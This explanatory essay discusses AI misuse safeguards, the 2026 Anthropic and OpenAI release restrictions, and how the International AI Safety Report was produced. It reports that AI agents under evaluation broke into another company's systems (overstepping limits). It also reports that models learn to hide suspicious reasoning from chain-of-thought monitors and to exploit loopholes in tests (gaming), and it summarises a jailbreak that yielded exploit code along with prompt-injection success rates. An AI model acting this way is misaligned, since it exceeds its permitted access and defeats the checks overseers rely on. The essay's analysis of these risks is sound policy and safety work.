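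A different objection is that holding models back can't work for long. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that as training gets cheaper, more organisations become able to build a dangerous model. The computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later one company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing than GPT-3 took. Some developers will always choose to release models without safeguards, and thieves may steal the weights of models that developers keep private.

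They therefore want governments and companies to spend more on reducing the damage a capability can do once it has spread. For phishing, the measures include making staff contact details harder to find, training staff to spot suspicious messages, and limiting who can open sensitive files. Better protection could also make it safe to publish model weights that would otherwise be too risky to release.

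But this kind of adaptation takes time, which holding a model back can provide. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions, and think restricting the most advanced models may remain feasible even when restricting every model above a fixed level of ability is not. The Institute similarly argues that strong safeguards on leading models can delay cheap, widespread misuse long enough for society to prepare. At the pace it measured for hacking, the delay is about four to seven months. That might be enough to repair the most serious flaws in widely used software, but probably not to develop and stockpile new vaccines. The argument for holding a model back is therefore strongest when defenders have a specific job to finish and get early access to the model to do it.

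### The release decisions of 2026

The closest match to what Clifford had in mind is from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, but did not offer it to the public. The company feared that people would use it to find and exploit flaws in computer networks.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either version without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both versions off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

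The government's stated reason for the restrictions was misuse, though of a kind Clifford hadn't emphasised. Lutnick warned in a letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He seems to have given no evidence for this. Bloomberg also saw the letter and reported, in an article carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), that he cited the relevant laws without explaining why the restrictions were necessary.

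An unnamed official gave a more specific explanation in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official said another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress only that the order rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". The government may also have had other motives. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* questions whether the order was about safety at all.

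The jailbreak seems to have been minor. Anthropic says that researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model then identified some software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested less capable models, several found the same flaws, and all of them, including an open-weight model, could write the same code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

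Clifford doesn't say how good safeguards must be before a developer may release a dangerous model, a gap in his argument that the dispute exposed. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading company could release a new model. It has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. A company has a reason to score jailbreaks of its own models low, so the proposal would be more convincing with an outside judge. Under this system, the same jailbreak would also be rated less serious as open models catch up.

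Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after less than three weeks. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick lifted the controls once Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The company had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and it says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. As a result, the model now refuses more harmless programming requests. In effect, the government held the model back until Anthropic improved a safeguard that had let very little through.

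With OpenAI's GPT-5.6, by contrast, the government stepped in before the release. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices cited security concerns and asked the company to limit the model to approved partners while the offices built a system for testing new models. About 20 companies got access on 26 June. Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that officials wanted to look for threats "ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse" before a wide release. Misuse was again part of the reason for limiting access, but this time as a risk that officials wanted to test for. The government approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

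Clifford doesn't discuss who should decide when a model is too dangerous to release, and this became the main controversy. A presidential order of 2 June had described early government access as voluntary and ruled out licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), Adam Conner argues that the government created a licensing system anyway, because companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge the decision in court. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts. The administration completed its voluntary framework in August without publishing it. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions*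 (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It depends on developers cooperating, which the US government can't expect Chinese companies to do. The government can therefore delay an American model whose developer could still add a filter or ban a user after release, while a Chinese company can publish weights that nobody can recall.

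## How the International AI Safety Report was made, and Clifford's part in it

The report Clifford worked on began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Thirty countries agreed there to build a shared understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI, and the UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and works at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

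The first version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), is usually called the Interim Report. It had 75 contributors and came out in May 2024 for the summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors and came out in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris. Both review existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them, but neither recommends policies.

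The writers struggled from the start to keep up with AI. They finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024, but before it came out, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had beaten all earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note to tell readers that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote their assessments. In October 2025 the team began publishing short Key Updates between the main editions.

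### Who decides what

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a short document of principles and procedures dated 1 February 2024, sets the rules for the first two versions of the report. It gives the chair the final decision on the report's scope, content and wording. The chair also appoints the writers, who draft the text and share credit for it, and a group of senior advisers, who guide and support the writers.

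The rules don't mention a scientific lead, but Sören Mindermann of Mila held that role for both versions. The January 2025 report lists the secretariat as the contact for all questions, and the scientific lead as an additional contact for questions about its content.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley could nominate one member, as could the European Union, the United Nations and, later, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The chair and secretariat try to get the members to agree. If they can't, the chair decides, and members who still disagree can have their view printed in a footnote or appendix. The UK government overstated the panel's role when it said in a press release that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing".

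The secretariat organises all of this. Under the 2024 rules, its staff:

- handle the recruitment of writers and advise the chair on whom to choose
- work with governments to set up the panel, and convene its meetings
- collect the panel's comments and coordinate the resulting edits
- advise the chair on making the report suitable for policymakers
- make sure the report is good enough and on time

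The secretariat also organised a review by civil society and industry, a step that isn't in the rules. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the chair and writers considered the reviewers' comments and used them where they thought it necessary. The January 2025 report names 19 civil society reviewers, including GovAI, and 14 from industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI is not on that list but is on the 2026 one.

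### What is known about Clifford's role

GovAI's biography of Clifford calls him project manager of the report presented in Seoul. This can't be confirmed from the Interim Report, which credits a "UK Government Secretariat" without naming its staff. The only secretariat member it names is Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila.

The January 2025 report names Clifford as one of eight secretariat members at the AI Safety Institute; two other members were at Mila. The list is alphabetical and gives no job titles, so it doesn't show what he did or whether he was still managing the project.

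| Publication | Date | UK secretariat staff named | Clifford listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | none | – |
| First full report | January 2025 | 8 | yes |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | 9 | no |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 8 | no |
| Second full report | February 2026 | 9 | no |

He had therefore probably left the secretariat by October 2025, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *First Key Update* (2025) came out. Three of the other seven people listed with him in January had also left by then, so his departure was not unusual.

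A project manager would normally have run much of the secretariat's listed work, but no public document shows which parts Clifford handled. He may have influenced the choice of writers or how the report explained things to policymakers, since the secretariat advised on both, but there is no evidence either way.

Nothing in the report can be treated as Clifford's opinion. According to its disclaimer, the January 2025 edition does not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. The disclaimer leaves out the secretariat, presumably because its members didn't write the report.

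### Whether the report was independent

Bengio writes in both early versions that it was important to him that the UK government had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence". The UK government goes further and says neither governments nor industry had any influence over the content.

Taken literally, the government's claim is too strong. Governments chose the panel, and some of its members were officials. The American member came from the Department of Commerce, and the UK's member in 2025 was the chief scientific adviser of the department responsible for the AI Safety Institute, which housed the secretariat. These members commented on drafts, as did companies whose products the report discusses. The claim is more believable if it is about who decided the final text, because neither governments nor companies could block a sentence.

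Two cases support this weaker version. Ireland's representative objected that the tone of the Interim Report was "excessively negative", and this was printed as a dissent. The United States withdrew its support from the 2026 edition. Bengio said the US had commented on earlier drafts but "declined to sign the final version", according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on reporting by TIME. It was unclear whether American officials disliked the content or were withdrawing from international cooperation more generally. The report was still published, with panel members from 29 nations instead of 30.

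Neither case tests independence from the UK, which matters more because the UK supplied the staff. A secretariat can influence a report without changing its text, for instance by suggesting one writer over another or by giving some comments more prominence in its summaries. The Mila staff in the secretariat and the published rules are partial checks on this.

Sources also disagree about who set those rules. The UK government says the chair and the panel agreed to them. Critics writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, say the UK imposed them on its own, and the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* does count publishing them among the Institute's achievements. Both accounts could be true if the UK wrote the rules and the chair and the panel accepted them afterwards.

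### The search for a permanent home

The Carnegie criticism comes from Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published that August after a workshop with researchers at Oxford. They thought the Interim Report was the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks, but they saw four limitations. The report covered only general-purpose AI, leaving out systems such as facial recognition. It dealt with risks, although many countries care at least as much about benefits. Most of the countries involved were rich. The report also relied on published sources, with no way to use companies' private data or hear from the public.

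Kwan Yee Ng, one of the many critics who wrote the paper, was also a writer on the report. The January 2025 secretariat included a Claire Dennis. One of the paper's two lead authors has the same name, but no source confirms that they are the same person.

Pouget and colleagues argue that no single report could fix all four problems, because the fixes conflict. Involving more governments makes them more likely to act on the findings, but it slows the work down. They give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line. The whole process usually takes five to seven years, which is too slow for a field that changes as fast as AI.

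They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce one on AI's risks and benefits in general, over several years and with governments closely involved. Independent scientists would produce the other at least once a year, on the risks of advanced AI only. The second report would continue the UK-led one but have a permanent host, and the paper compares three candidates for that role.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
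|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | uncertain | mixed | strong | weak |
| OECD | strong | mixed | mixed | mixed |
| International Science Council | uncertain | strong | mixed | strong |

None of the options does well on everything. Pouget and colleagues advised against having the UN host the technical report as well, partly because it had no secretariat as knowledgeable as the one at the UK Institute. But they thought a UN-led scientific report would be the best option if there could be only one report. Their comparison of the secretariats is the nearest thing to an outside assessment of the team Clifford belonged to, and it is favourable, although it doesn't mention him.

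The report's organisers have since followed part of this plan. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm from the 2026 edition to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, and said that this would complement the UN's work. The narrower scope worsens the first limitation if the report is judged alone, but it makes sense if another body covers the omitted topics. Companies can now comment on drafts, though this still falls far short of a system for sharing their private data.

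In early 2025 the UK agreed to keep providing the report's secretariat until the countries found a suitable long-term home for it. A year later the secretariat was still at the AI Security Institute, according to a press release from Bengio's office, International AI Safety Report (2026). No later announcement appears to name a new host or a date for a third edition.

The UN General Assembly set up its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel. Its preliminary report, described in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), came out on 1 July and covers subjects from agriculture to child safety.

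There are now two reports, but the UN's is less like the climate panel's than Pouget and colleagues wanted. Independent experts write it, and the paper had warned that a purely scientific UN process might weaken the treatment of AI risks without winning over governments. The UN panel has at least worked quickly, publishing a brief on 21 September about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief, including its finding that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities.

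Having Bengio lead both makes them easier to coordinate. Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing some experts and staff for this reason, but also warned that if the two became too closely connected, trouble in one could spread to the other.

### What the editions conclude about safeguards

The Interim Report concluded that developers had various technical methods for reducing risks but that "they all have limitations". Clifford had reached a similar conclusion about his six techniques five months earlier. This doesn't show that he influenced the report, since the view was common among researchers. The two conclusions are also not entirely independent, because GovAI was among the organisations that commented on the Interim Report, and Markus Anderljung, who gave Clifford feedback on his draft, also gave feedback on the November 2025 update.

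That update, the *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), is about safeguards and is the easiest edition to compare with Clifford's post. He mostly assesses the techniques one at a time, while the update describes how developers combine them, a strategy called defence-in-depth. The first layer is training, followed by filters on the finished product, tools for tracing what happens after release, and finally society's ability to withstand harm.

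The benefit depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If the same disguise works against every layer, up to 10% get through. The update cites research in which attackers defeated several layers by designing a separate trick for each, so a skilled attacker may succeed much more often than one time in a thousand.

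The update also has better numbers than Clifford could find in 2023. AI developers reported that attackers who had ten attempts at a "prompt injection" succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have roughly a 7% chance of success. These figures are only indirect evidence about misuse, because in the usual kind of prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the AI reads, such as a web page, and the user may be the victim.

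Clifford's account and the update largely agree that users can undo safeguards once they have a model's weights. The update reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, a technique he left out. It calls protections for open-weight models "immature" overall, and describes filtering the training data as more robust than the alternatives. Filtering is difficult to use against hacking, though, because the programming skill that helps an attacker is also one of the main things customers pay for.

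Monitoring has become more complicated since Clifford wrote about it. According to the update, developers who already check requests and answers can also monitor a model's internal computations and its chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Using what they find to train the model can backfire, because the model may learn to leave suspicious steps out of its written reasoning while still producing the harmful output. The update also covers watermarking, which Clifford left out, as a way to trace misuse after release.

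The update and the 2026 report also return to Clifford's question of when a model is too dangerous to release. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had tried to answer it in documents called Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. A framework typically lists levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help make a biological weapon, and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one, such as strengthening security, restricting access or delaying the model.

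These documents are a more specific version of Clifford's suggestion, but many of their measures are voluntary, and many of the frameworks don't explain how a given level of ability would lead to real-world harm. One study cited in the update found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly and had done worst at protecting model weights from theft.

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all faced something close to the situation Clifford had imagined. Their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. All three released the models with extra safeguards. The update contains no judgment on whether they should have waited, because the report makes no policy recommendations. Clifford was writing under his own name, so he was free to suggest that developers might have to wait.

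Clifford's post starts from the idea that testing finds a dangerous capability and a safeguard then deals with it. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore miss a dangerous capability at the testing stage and release the model without the safeguards it needs.
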